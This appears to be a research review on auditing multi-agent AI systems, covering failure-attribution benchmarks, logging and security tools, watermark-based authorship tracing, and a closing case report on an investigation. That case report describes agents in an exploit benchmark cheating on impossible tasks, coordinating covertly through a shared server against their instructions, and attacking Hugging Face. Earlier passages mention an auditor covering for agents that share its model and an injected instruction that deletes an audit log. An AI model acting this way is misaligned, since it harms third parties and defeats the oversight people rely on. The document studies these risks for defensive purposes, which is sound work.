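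An auditor might also share an interest with the agents it examines, for example if both run on the same model or belong to the same company. Failure attribution benchmarks can't show whether a model would cover for another, because the model being tested gains nothing by naming one agent over another. The people who run the auditor may have more to gain, and Naagarajan and Streif warn that a company could use a cheap detector to find failed runs and quietly drop them before anyone else looks. They recommend keeping the detector's alerts in the audit record so that an outsider can see if someone has removed or filtered them.

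## Controlled comparisons: what auditors gain from seeing the system's structure

Most benchmark tests give different auditors the same trace. A smaller group of experiments keeps the auditor the same and changes what it can see. These experiments can help the travel company decide whether to show an auditor how its system is put together or only what the agents wrote.

### What a company can expose

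Besides the agents' messages, the company could show an auditor:

- the role of each agent and the instructions in its prompt
- each agent's permissions, such as the mail agent's right to send email
- the version of each model, tool and template
- delegation links, meaning which agent gave a task to which
- data dependencies, meaning which earlier results each step used
- the contents of the shared workspace, and which agent wrote and read each item

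The company knows the roles, permissions and versions before a run begins. Delegations, dependencies and workspace use arise during the run, so the software has to record them as they happen, or somebody has to infer them afterwards.

*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) extends the list to the agents' goals, plans and beliefs. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for explaining a single model's output are not enough when agents share memory and build on each other's decisions. Both papers survey ideas, and neither tests whether an auditor does better with the extra material.

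### The same events as a log and as a graph

Suppose a customer asks the travel company whether her ticket is refundable. It is not, but she receives an email saying it is. In this invented record, the middle column is the flat log, and the right-hand column adds the links of a graph.

| Entry | What the log says | What the step relied on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Fares agent saves a note in the workspace: refundable | The fare database |
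| 2 | 09:01 Terms agent saves a note in the workspace: not refundable | The railway's conditions |
| 3 | 09:02 Drafting agent writes that the ticket is refundable | Entry 1 |
| 4 | 09:03 Checking agent approves the draft | Entries 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 09:04 Mail agent sends the email | Entries 3 and 4 |

Anyone who reads only the log will probably conclude that the drafting and checking agents both ignored a correct note in the workspace. In the graph, no link leads from that note (entry 2) to anything else, so neither agent used it. The checking agent compared the draft with the same wrong note that the draft came from, so its check was worthless as a second opinion. An auditor can therefore learn from the graph, but not from the log, whether anyone who could have stopped the email had the right information. This affects the repair, because the company should change the agents' instructions if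 they read the correct note and ignored it, but should change how the workspace delivers notes if they never opened it.

In Audita, agents provide these links by citing their sources in signed messages. Here, the workspace software could provide them by recording which notes each agent opened. Such a record establishes what an agent received, but not what influenced it. A missing link is therefore better evidence that a note wasn't used than a link is that it was, because the drafting agent may open a note without using it but can't use a note that never reached it.

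An AI model could also infer the links from the text of the log, but that would be useless for this email, because the log's text would be the same whether or not the agents had opened the terms agent's note. Unlike a recorded graph, which adds evidence, an inferred graph only reorganizes what the auditor already has. Nearly all the experiments so far use inferred graphs.

### Giving the auditor more evidence

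The main exception is *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which varied the evidence itself. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs. CaptainAgent and Magentic-One produced 176 of them, and the other 44 come from SWE-agent, a single agent for software work whose modules are treated as the components that might be at fault. Each record contains everything the agents received and wrote at each step, along with their prompts and tools and the system's design documents and code.

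The researchers hid parts of this material from an AI auditor that could search the record piece by piece. The auditor always had the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed.

| What the auditor sees besides the agents' outputs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 17% |
| Configuration and design of the system | 56% | 19% |
| What each agent received | 57% | 23% |
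| Both | 66% | 30% |

The paper reports a 76% overall gain in finding the step, but this is relative to a low starting point. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points, or about 29 more runs out of 220.

Seeing the configuration and design raised the auditor's score on the step by 7 points if it could also see what each agent had received, but by only 2 points if it couldn't. A simpler auditor that read the whole trace in one prompt had the same gains. A plausible explanation is that an agent's job description helps mainly when the auditor can see what the agent had to work with. In the refund case, an auditor who knows that the checking agent was supposed to verify the terms still has to find out whether that agent received them.

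The experts' labelling rule may exaggerate the value of knowing the roles. If an early mistake was still recoverable and a later agent had the job of catching it, the experts put the decisive fault where that agent missed it. Under this rule, the checking agent would be at fault for the refund email, not the fares agent. An auditor can hardly apply the rule without knowing which agent was supposed to check. The experiment also hid or revealed the prompts, tools, documents and code together, so its results don't show which of them mattered.

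Letting the auditor rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy by another 3 points, to 33.3%, a smaller gain than the hidden evidence had given. Early mistakes were still hard to find, even with the full record. In the Magentic-One runs, the auditor found the faulty step 8% of the time when it was in the first third of the run, compared with 52% when it was in the last third. The paper suggests that a bad plan often has no visible effect until much later.

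### Rearranging the same evidence

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the CaptainAgent runs from Who&When, a set of failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published with expert labels, in several forms. The simplest change was to group consecutive steps by the same agent, which requires no AI. For an "influence graph", a model then summarised what each group received and produced, and linked two groups if the later one had inherited an error from the earlier. For an "adaptive" graph, a model decided how to divide up each run and which links to draw, and the auditor could move around the graph and open the raw steps behind it.

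The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model found the faulty step.

| What the model reads | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 46.4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| Log grouped by agent | 48.8 | 48.4 | 45.2 |
| Influence graph | 52.0 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Adaptive graph that the model explores | 55.2 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

The two weaker models more than doubled their scores when the log was merely grouped. Since grouping adds no information, the raw log must have already contained much of what they needed, but they couldn't use it. Claude Opus 5 gained far less. Each of its improvements amounts to three or four runs out of 125, and Bakish and colleagues elsewhere treat differences of up to four runs as noise, though its total gain of 11 runs is more convincing. If this pattern holds, better models will need less help with a log's layout but will still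 need any evidence the log lacks.

*DeFA* comes closest to isolating the effect of the links. In its method, a model builds a graph of how errors spread through a run, and a final stage picks the decisive step. The researchers removed the links and a model's written explanations of how the error had spread from the final stage, but kept every candidate step and its text. Step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, or 23 fewer correct answers across 184 runs. The links and explanations together helped this auditor, but the test does not separate the effect of the structure from that of the written analysis.

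Other results are less favourable. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the paper that introduced CHIEF, gave a model a graph of each Magentic-One run without any guidance on how to use it. Step accuracy rose from 5.2% with a direct prompt to 19.0% with the graph, but agent accuracy fell from 50.0% to 37.9%. The paper attributes the drop to "cognitive overload" but did not measure it, so this explanation is a guess. The complete method, which also guides the model's search of the graph and tests each suspected cause, reached 29.3% step accuracy and 77.6% agent accuracy.

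Inferred links can also be wrong. *ASCon* (2026) trains a graph-based model for failure attribution. When its developers replaced the graph's plain links with dependencies inferred by another AI model, step accuracy fell by about 6 points on both coding and maths runs, although agent accuracy rose by about 3 points on the coding runs. The developers suspect that some of the inferred links were spurious or too broad. An auditor would avoid this problem if the system recorded the links itself, but none of these experiments compares recorded links with inferred ones.

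It is also unclear how much an auditor gains from having the correct answer to the task. Having the answer raised step accuracy from 26.1% to 30.3% on TraceElephant, and from 45.6% to 52.0% for CHIEF on the CaptainAgent runs. But with Bakish and colleagues' adaptive graph, Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the answer (52.0%) than without it (55.2%). The correct answer shows that the result was wrong, which the auditor in these tests already knows, and may reveal little about where the run went wrong.

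AuditBench (2026) and Anthropic's work on alignment auditing agents (2025) also gave AI investigators different tools and levels of access. These investigators examine a single model at a time, so the results are evidence about how much access an auditor needs, but not about whether it can follow the coordination between agents.

### Human reviewers

There is much less evidence on human auditors. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool that shows the messages exchanged within a team of agents. A user can edit an earlier message and restart the team from that point, and an overview shows each new attempt as a column beside the original.

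In the first part of the study, six people at Microsoft, all experienced with language models, had 15 minutes to look for errors in each of two failed runs of a five-agent team. They used the full tool for one run and a version without the restarts and the overview for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but the participants' descriptions of the errors were equally good with both versions. They spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, so the extra features had little time to make a difference.

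In the second part, eight other people were given a list of the known errors and half an hour to steer a failed run to the correct answer. Two succeeded. On average, the participants rated restarting 4.9 out of 5 and the overview 4.1, but these ratings are opinions, and this part had no comparison group. That six people liked a tool but found no more with it is weak evidence either way, though it is a good reason not to rely on ratings alone.

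Two newer studies measured accuracy and found larger effects, but they studied agents that write software rather than teams of agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool that shows an agent's run as a conversation, next to a history of every change the agent made to the code. Twelve participants, in two groups, read failed runs and tried to find the bug in the agent's own program. Those with the tool succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and those with conventional methods in 2 of 12. With so few attempts, chance could account for some of the difference.

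In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a map of linked steps. People were correct 95% of the time with the map and 76% of the time with the agent's ordinary logs. They were also faster with the map, taking 44.0 seconds instead of 99.7. This is the best sign so far that structure helps human readers. Still, the tool's developers ran the test, and following one agent through a coding job is easier than working out which of several agents knew about a customer's refund terms.

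Before they built VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most reviewed a run only after it had finished. They doubted the summaries agents write about their own work and preferred to see the actions. They also complained that logs show isolated symptoms, such as a failed command, so users have to work out what led to them. These are also opinions, but they agree with the experiments in which AI auditors did better once somebody had connected the steps.

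### What exposure costs

More material can make an auditor less accurate. *DeFA* normally has its model read one segment of a long run in full, with summaries of the others. When the researchers treated each run as a single segment, step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. Extra structure also costs money to process. CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens (word fragments) on an average Magentic-One run, compared with about 22,000 for a direct prompt.

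A summary can leave out the fact that matters, so each box in the adaptive graph lists the raw steps it covers, and the auditor can open them. As the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4 investigated several raw steps in 86.5% of runs and answered from the graph alone in 1.6%. This supports linking summaries to the evidence, at least for an AI auditor instructed to check it, but a human auditor who is short of time may not open the links.

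Written explanations can also mislead auditors. In the refund case, the checking agent might write "approved after comparison with the workspace", which is true but gives the wrong impression. Raza and colleagues distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, or whether it reflects how the system really reached its result, and its usefulness to the reader. A useful but unfaithful explanation is worse than none because the auditor will act on it. Auditors should treat explanations, like an agent's other written reasoning, only as leads.

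Companies have reason to treat prompts, tool lists and code as trade secrets. TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how much this secrecy hinders auditors. Hiding the configuration and design from the searching auditor lowered its step accuracy by 7 points, and hiding what the agents had received lowered it by 11. The usual solution proposed is layered access, where an independent auditor could see the configuration under a confidentiality agreement, while customers and the public would get something shorter. Raza and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for each outcome, with a summary of the plan, the tool calls, hashes of the evidence, and information on policy and fairness. They have not yet tested whether anyone can audit a system with it.

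The 11-point loss is a problem for privacy, because the material the agents received also contains the customers' data. For the leaked medical note, the company could redact names and replace the note with a code that stays the same wherever the note appears. An auditor could then follow the code from the booking file through the workspace to the email without learning the diagnosis. A good record of the links can therefore make up for some of the missing content, but not all of it, since someone still has to judge the wording of the email. TraceElephant removed whole categories of evidence, so it does not estimate the loss from partial redaction.

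Revealing the system's structure also creates a security risk. An attacker with a diagram of permissions and delegation could see which agent can send email and which check they would have to bypass. This is a good reason not to publish the diagram, but a weak reason to withhold it from an authorized auditor, who can work with it on the company's premises or through an account that logs every access.

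### The missing experiment

No study here isolates what an auditor gains from structure that the system itself recorded. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tests structure together with prompts and code, the graph experiments use inferred links rather than recorded ones, and the studies of people test tools that combine several features.

A better experiment would start with a multi-agent system that records every delegation, tool call and read of shared memory. The researchers would plant known faults, such as an unapproved change or a leaked note, in some runs and leave others without faults. Some of the faults should be visible only in the connections between agents. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that small errors by many agents can add up to harm that an audit of each agent alone would miss. The paper's simulations, with up to 100 agents,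 tested ways to correct such behaviour but not whether auditors notice it.

The researchers would then assign each run at random to one of four views:

- the flat log
- the log with links that an AI model inferred from it
- the log with the links that the system recorded
- the log with the recorded links scrambled

The scrambled version is a control. If auditors did as well with it as with the true links, the benefit would come from the layout or from the encouragement to read carefully. Human and AI auditors would both take part, and no person would see the same run twice. Each auditor would judge whether the system broke a stated rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence was enough to decide. The researchers would measure time and false accusations as well as correct verdicts, because an auditor who always blames the most obvious suspect will be right whenever that suspect is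 responsible.

Such a test would take human auditors about 800 hours in total. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in correct verdicts, it would need roughly 390 independent verdicts for each view. The MP-Bench experts needed half an hour per run, so each view would take about 200 hours of expert reading. A test with AI auditors alone would cost far less and could at least establish whether recorded links are better than inferred ones. If they are, companies would have a reason to design their systems to record links from the start.

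## Measurements of tools and public agent code

Researchers can examine public code to see whether existing systems keep the records an auditor needs, and time the recording software to measure how much time recording adds. They can also test how much an auditor could recover without the logs.

Much of this evidence comes from one group. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues rely on three tools: Agent Audit, which inspects an agent's code before release; Aegis, which checks and records tool calls during a run; and implicit execution tracing, which helps to identify afterwards which agent wrote which part of a text. *Auditable Agents* shares all three of the Agent Audit paper's authors, two of the three behind Aegis, and two of the seven behind the tracing method. Yue Zhao is on all four papers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say independent replication would strengthen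 their case.

### Are existing agents built to be audited?

Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, examined the software that surrounds the AI model in 70 public agent projects, from a list fixed on 23 March 2026. Of these projects, 40% had no audit capability, 20% kept structured records, and 5% (three or four projects) kept records that would reveal tampering. The rest presumably had simpler logs. More capable projects did not reliably have more mature controls, so a company can't assume that a more advanced framework will come with a better log.

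These are one person's classifications, made with help from AI agents and based on public documents where the code was unavailable. Wei found the projects through keyword searches and references, not by random sampling. A few mistakes could halve or double the 5%, but tamper-evident records would be common only if a great many of the classifications were wrong.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that looks for security flaws in an agent's code and settings without running the agent. The program treats text from users and from the model as untrusted, and checks whether such text can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command, without passing a safety check. It also looks for exposed passwords, excessive privileges and unsafe settings for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. Suppose the travel company's records agent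 has a lookup tool that puts the model's text straight into a database query. A malicious message from a customer could lead the model to write a query that deletes bookings, and Agent Audit is designed to flag such a tool.

Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit to scan six well-known open-source projects: OpenHands, SWE-agent, Generative Agents, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. They report 617 findings, of which Agent Audit classed 269 as critical. Tool misuse, which here means tools that accept unchecked input from the model, accounted for 64% of the findings. Some of the projects are research code that few companies would deploy. For example, MLAgentBench is a benchmark, and Generative Agents simulates human characters in a virtual world.

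A raw count of findings is a poor estimate of the number of flaws. Nian and colleagues call the scan a conservative lower bound, which would be right if nearly all 617 findings were real flaws, but they don't say how many a person confirmed, and only 134 were in the program's highest confidence tier. When they scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. Of the other 65, 31 were confirmed and 34 still needed manual review. The six projects may have had a much lower rate of false positives than OpenClaw.

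*AgentLens* (2026), which presents a rival tool, also notes that a flaw in the code may be impossible to trigger when the agent runs. The paper reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents.

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 known flaws in a benchmark of 22 code samples and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 respectively, with no false alarms. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built the benchmark themselves, and 10 of its flaws are in MCP settings, which the other two scanners do not analyse. The result is good evidence that general-purpose scanners miss flaws peculiar to agents, but weaker evidence of how Agent Audit would perform on unfamiliar code. The evidence is particularly weak for multi-agent systems, because Agent Audit follows data only within a single function and so would not trace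 the medical note from the records agent to the drafting agent.

Even a perfect count of security flaws would be only an indirect sign of poor auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for auditability, because a tool with unchecked inputs can't produce trustworthy records, and auditors can't establish which agent was responsible if agents don't verify each other's identity. Some attacks also destroy evidence. In one example in the Aegis paper, an instruction hidden in customer feedback leads an agent to issue a database command that deletes the audit log.

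But the travel company's lookup tool could be open to attack while a separate server kept a full copy of every query, and the company's mail tool could be secure yet leave the text of every email out of the log. The medical note leaked without any attacker. Nian and colleagues matched each category of security flaw to at least one of their five properties of a good record, but this matching is their judgement. They list as an open problem whether a scan of the code could directly predict which evidence will be missing. A scanner that checked whether the mail tool logs the text it sends would be more useful to an auditor than a count of injection flaws.

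In *AgentOps*, Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) survey 17 observability tools and warn of missing links between steps. Nian and colleagues, who cite the survey, find nothing in it on assigning responsibility or protecting the record from changes. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) compare their program with three observability platforms, Langfuse, Helicone and Arize. They credit all three with an audit trail, but with no means of blocking a call, applying a policy or holding a call for human review. A log that the operator can edit may count as an audit trail in such a comparison, so a buyer would need to ask what the term means.

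Auditability has also received little attention in research on the security of coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of that field, places only one paper in its category for provenance and auditability. That paper's system, Agent-Sentry, learns which sequences of actions are normal and flags departures from them. Its main purpose is defence, and in two benchmarks it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful attacks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through.

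Commercial systems may be more or less auditable than public code. Nian and colleagues examined only open-source projects and note that companies may have internal audit systems that outsiders can't see. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a product that logs every tool call in an append-only, hash-chained record. Such logging is therefore available to companies, but the document doesn't show how many use it.

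### What recording costs

Aegis works between the model and its tools. When the mail agent's model issues a call to send an email, Aegis intercepts the call and pauses the agent. It extracts all the text in the call and compares it with 22 patterns of attacks and data leaks. It then checks the call against the company's rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records the decision and the call's full inputs and output in a signed log.

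This would have filled the biggest gap in the travel company's log, because the inputs to the mail tool include the text of the email. Aegis could also have corrected the fault in the approval, because a reviewer who releases a held request sees its full inputs, so the approval applies to that exact text. If Aegis had held every customer email for review, the revised version would have been a new request, and the employee could have noticed the medical note. The pattern scan alone would probably have let the email through, since the kinds of personal data Yuan and colleagues name include card numbers and passwords for software services, but not medical conditions.

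Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 consecutive tool calls. The checking service added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds in 1% of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the difference. A job with 20 tool calls would take about a sixth of a second longer. The service ran locally, however, and running it in a distant data centre would add network delay to every call.

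Results from three other systems allow a rough check of the figure. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a program that compares each tool call with 170 rules and seven patterns of multi-step attack, and uses an AI model to judge ambiguous cases. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes similar checks built into the core of an operating system. Microsoft's figure comes from internal tests of its own product.

| System | Operation timed | Delay per call |
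|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Interception, communication with the checking service, scan and rules | 8.3 ms (median) |
| *AgentTrust* | Rule checks from start to finish, without the AI judge | A few ms |
| Microsoft | Policy check only | Under 1 ms |
| *Governed MCP* | Writing one hash-chained audit record | 0.00073 ms |

The rows cover different operations on different machines, so they don't show which system is fastest. But the last figure is less than one ten-thousandth of the first, which suggests that writing a tamper-evident record takes almost no time and that most of the delay comes from checking the call and passing messages between programs.

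All four figures come from the systems' own developers, and none comes from a multi-agent system in everyday use. Yuan and colleagues made their calls one after another, whereas a dozen agents might contact the checking service at once and have to queue.

None of the four gives a figure for storage, but it can be roughly estimated. In the tests of CHIEF, a prompt for reading an average Magentic-One run used about 22,000 tokens, or around 90 KB of text. At that size, 10,000 runs a day would take up about 320 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. Storing everything each agent received would take several times more space, since agents often receive much of the same history at every step. Even then, storing the data would probably be less of a burden than protecting the personal information in it.

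Human review is likely to take far more time than either. The agent stops work while Aegis holds a request, and the request times out after five minutes. If the travel company sent 300 emails a day and an employee spent a minute reviewing each, the reviews would take five hours a day.

#### What the Aegis tests can support

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in Yuan and colleagues' test. They took the attacks from published techniques and earlier benchmarks, and Aegis's patterns target many of the same techniques. The test therefore shows that Aegis works as intended against known kinds of attack, but it doesn't measure how often Aegis would block attacks in general. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, a program that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of blocking them all. Real attackers can also study the patterns, which are public, and write attacks that don't match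 them.

The test on harmless calls is more informative about everyday use. Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition that resembled an attack. Allowing for chance, the true rate for similar calls is probably between 0.4% and 2.6%. At a rate of 1.2%, 21% of jobs with 20 tool calls would have at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent. The company could make an exception for the tool that runs such queries, but it would then have less protection on a tool that might need it.

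The Auditability Card for Aegis discloses an incomplete responsibility chain, which is its biggest weakness for a multi-agent system. For the leaked note, the record would identify the mail agent and perhaps the employee's session, but not the planner's instructions or the drafting agent's revision. Nian and colleagues do not explain how to capture the whole chain unless every framework uses the same event format.

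A call that bypasses Aegis leaves no entry of its own, and the signatures and hash chain can't reveal the omission. If an agent ran a script that sent emails directly, the log might show that the script started but not what it sent.

How much a company can record also depends on where its agents run. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) gives the example of publishing data outside the company, which may appear as a typed command in a coding tool, a tool call in another framework or a change of session on a hosted platform. Control is strongest when the recording software runs inside the agent's own program, and weakest when it only receives reports afterwards. Wang therefore wants each approval record to show whether the approval could have stopped the action. Otherwise, an auditor who sees "approved" in an imported log might assume that a person reviewed an email before it was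 sent.

Wang tested the scheme on 96 traces, expanded from 24 cases. Without the part that protects the record's integrity, the system made the same decisions about which actions to allow, but its proofs were no longer stable. A company could therefore lose the protection on its records without any visible change in how its agents work.

### What survives when the logs are lost

The text that agents produce often remains available after the log of how they produced it is gone. An employee may paste the agents' report into an email, or a supplier may delete its records after a month. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called implicit execution tracing, which marks the text itself so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each part.

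A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. The method gives each agent a secret key. At each step, the method uses the key and the preceding text to shuffle the vocabulary, then slightly raises some scores and lowers others according to a fixed pattern along the shuffled order. The agent still writes normal sentences, but it picks the tokens with raised scores slightly more often than it otherwise would.

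The auditor has a registry of the agents' keys. For each token *j* in the text and each agent *a*, the auditor repeats the shuffle and looks up *x*ⱼ(*a*), which is positive if that agent's key favoured the token and negative if it did not. The average over a window of *w* tokens that starts at position *t* is

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + *x*ₜ₊₁(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊𝓌₋₁(*a*)) / *w*.

The positive and negative values roughly cancel out for agents that did not write the passage, while the average tends to be above zero for the agent that did. For example, if the opening of a travel report scores 0.20 for the drafting agent and 0.01 for the records agent, and the ending scores 0.02 and 0.18, the drafting agent probably wrote the opening and the records agent the ending. To find the boundary, the program looks for a lasting change in the gap between the two highest scores.

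Nian, Cao and colleagues tested the method on groups of four to six agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The agents worked in a chain, a star or a tree, and each of the nine combinations of group size and arrangement had 484 samples. The table gives the share of tokens that each method assigned to the right agent.

| Method | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Two AI models that read the text without any keys | 0.192–0.321 |
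| Statistical model that compares the text with samples typical of each agent | 0.729–0.766 |
| Two older watermarks, with a separate key for each agent | 0.744–0.842 |
| Implicit execution tracing | 0.818–0.867 |

The AI models did little better than guessing. The new method beat the better of the older watermarks by only 2 to 7 percentage points in each setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own mark rather than from the choice of marking scheme.

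The new method had a larger advantage in recovering the order of the agents' passages in the finished text. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.912–0.949, compared with at most 0.617 for the older watermarks. The order of passages can differ from the network through which the agents communicated. If the records agent's paragraph follows the planner's, the planner may have sent the records agent a message, or a third agent may have joined two paragraphs whose writers never had contact.

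#### Finding the agent at fault without names

A second experiment used failed runs from Who&When. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from the transcripts, used the marks to restore the names, and asked Llama-3.1-8B which agent had caused the failure. The scores measure how often the model identified the agent at fault, not how often the method identified a passage's author. The table gives percentages for the three ways of prompting the model.

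| Prompting method | Marked text, names intact | Names removed, then restored from the marks | Names removed, no marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54.16 | 24.45 | 4.17 |
| Step by step | 33.13 | 21.51 | 0.00 |
| Binary search | 42.71 | 21.98 | 0.00 |

Nian and colleagues describe the 21.51–24.45% as "non-trivial", but comparing it with 0–4.17% is too generous, because without marks every agent in the transcript has the same generic name and the model has almost no way to give the right one. An auditor with the registry would have a list of agents, and picking one at random is right 23.7% of the time across all of Who&When, about as often as the model is with the restored transcripts. The experiment shows that the marks can restore some correct names to a transcript, but not that this helps an auditor find the agent at fault. A better attribution method than a small model with a simple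 prompt might benefit more from the restored names.

The marks helped more when the names were kept but the boundaries between messages were scrambled. In that condition, the model correctly identified the agent at fault in 35–37% of cases with the marks and 25–34% without them.

#### What the method needs

Every agent has to add its mark while it writes, so the method does not work on text from an unmarked system. It also requires access to the model's token scores, so a company that rents its model would probably need the supplier to add the marks. Nian, Cao and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of maths problems, but with only 100 problems in each set, they could have missed a loss of several percentage points.

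Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders barely affected the results, which is useful for companies that have to redact their text. When the auditor already knew the boundaries between passages, translating the text into Chinese and back or replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text each reduced token accuracy by more than 5 points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test attempts to remove or forge the marks. A stolen key would presumably let a thief imitate an agent, as it does with signatures.

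The method worked best with a window of 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so it might miss a short phrase that one agent inserted into another's paragraph. In the travel company's case, the marks would correctly identify the drafting agent as the writer of the sentence about the medical condition. They would not lead the auditor to the records agent, which put the note in the shared workspace but wrote none of the email. They also would not show that the employee had approved a different text.

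## A case report: the investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and intended each agent to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other on a server that supplied them with software. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

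Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. It then agreed to an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI released its own technical report.

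The investigators had seven questions to answer rather than criteria to apply, so the investigation was not quite an audit. The questions were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The instructions did provide one criterion, because they told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. It is therefore easy to conclude that the agents broke their instructions. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and staff had met any standard, so in their report the investigators traced responsibility for the attack only as far back as the agents and their tasks.

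### Rebuilding the week from two records

This multi-agent system was unplanned, so there was no plan for recording it. A chart of roles and delegation links drawn before the run would have shown tens of thousands of agents with no connections. The investigators had to work out the structure from what the agents left on the server and from individual agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning.

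OpenAI had copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of the server that the agents used as their main message board. About 1.2 million of these had names that began with the agents' usual prefix for messages. About 87% of those were fragments of files, which the investigators pieced together into about 6,000 files. They also identified about 63,000 separate messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they checked the other 18.8 million entries and concluded that these were not deliberate communication.

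During the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete this collection was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI found six in a more thorough search, and a larger test of its own suggested that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

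For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the two models and the week in question that mentioned the message board. That made 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with the earlier ones. The investigators sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six more they found the agent but not the action, and for one they found neither. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the true figures could be as low as about 95% and 86%.

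This test largely solves a problem with Nian and colleagues' metrics, that an auditor with an incomplete log does not know how much is missing. The server and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so the investigators could use one to measure the gaps in the other. The test can't detect an agent that took part but posted nothing, or posted only elsewhere.

The missing transcripts had also led the investigators to misread the ones they had. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in messages, and they took it for a stage of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

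To connect writers with readers, an AI model went through each transcript and picked out the most important messages that the agent had written or read. Matching the written messages to the read ones let the investigators follow a task from one agent to the next, which gave them a rough delegation graph. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the same coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The matched collection also contained about 110,000 messages counted as distinct, which is more than the board held. Wijk and colleagues think most of the excess are messages that agents tried and failed to post.

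#### Dating the actions

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw that it was 14:00 and, ten steps later, that it was 14:20, the investigators dated the fourth step after the first reading to 14:08.

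The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. This test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, and the estimates are worse where there are few of them. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times read directly from the transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten estimated ones were right to within a few minutes.

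OpenAI's own timeline provides a further check.

| Event | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 9:40 | 10 July, 9:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses internal data | 11 July, about 4:40 | 11 July, 4:38 |
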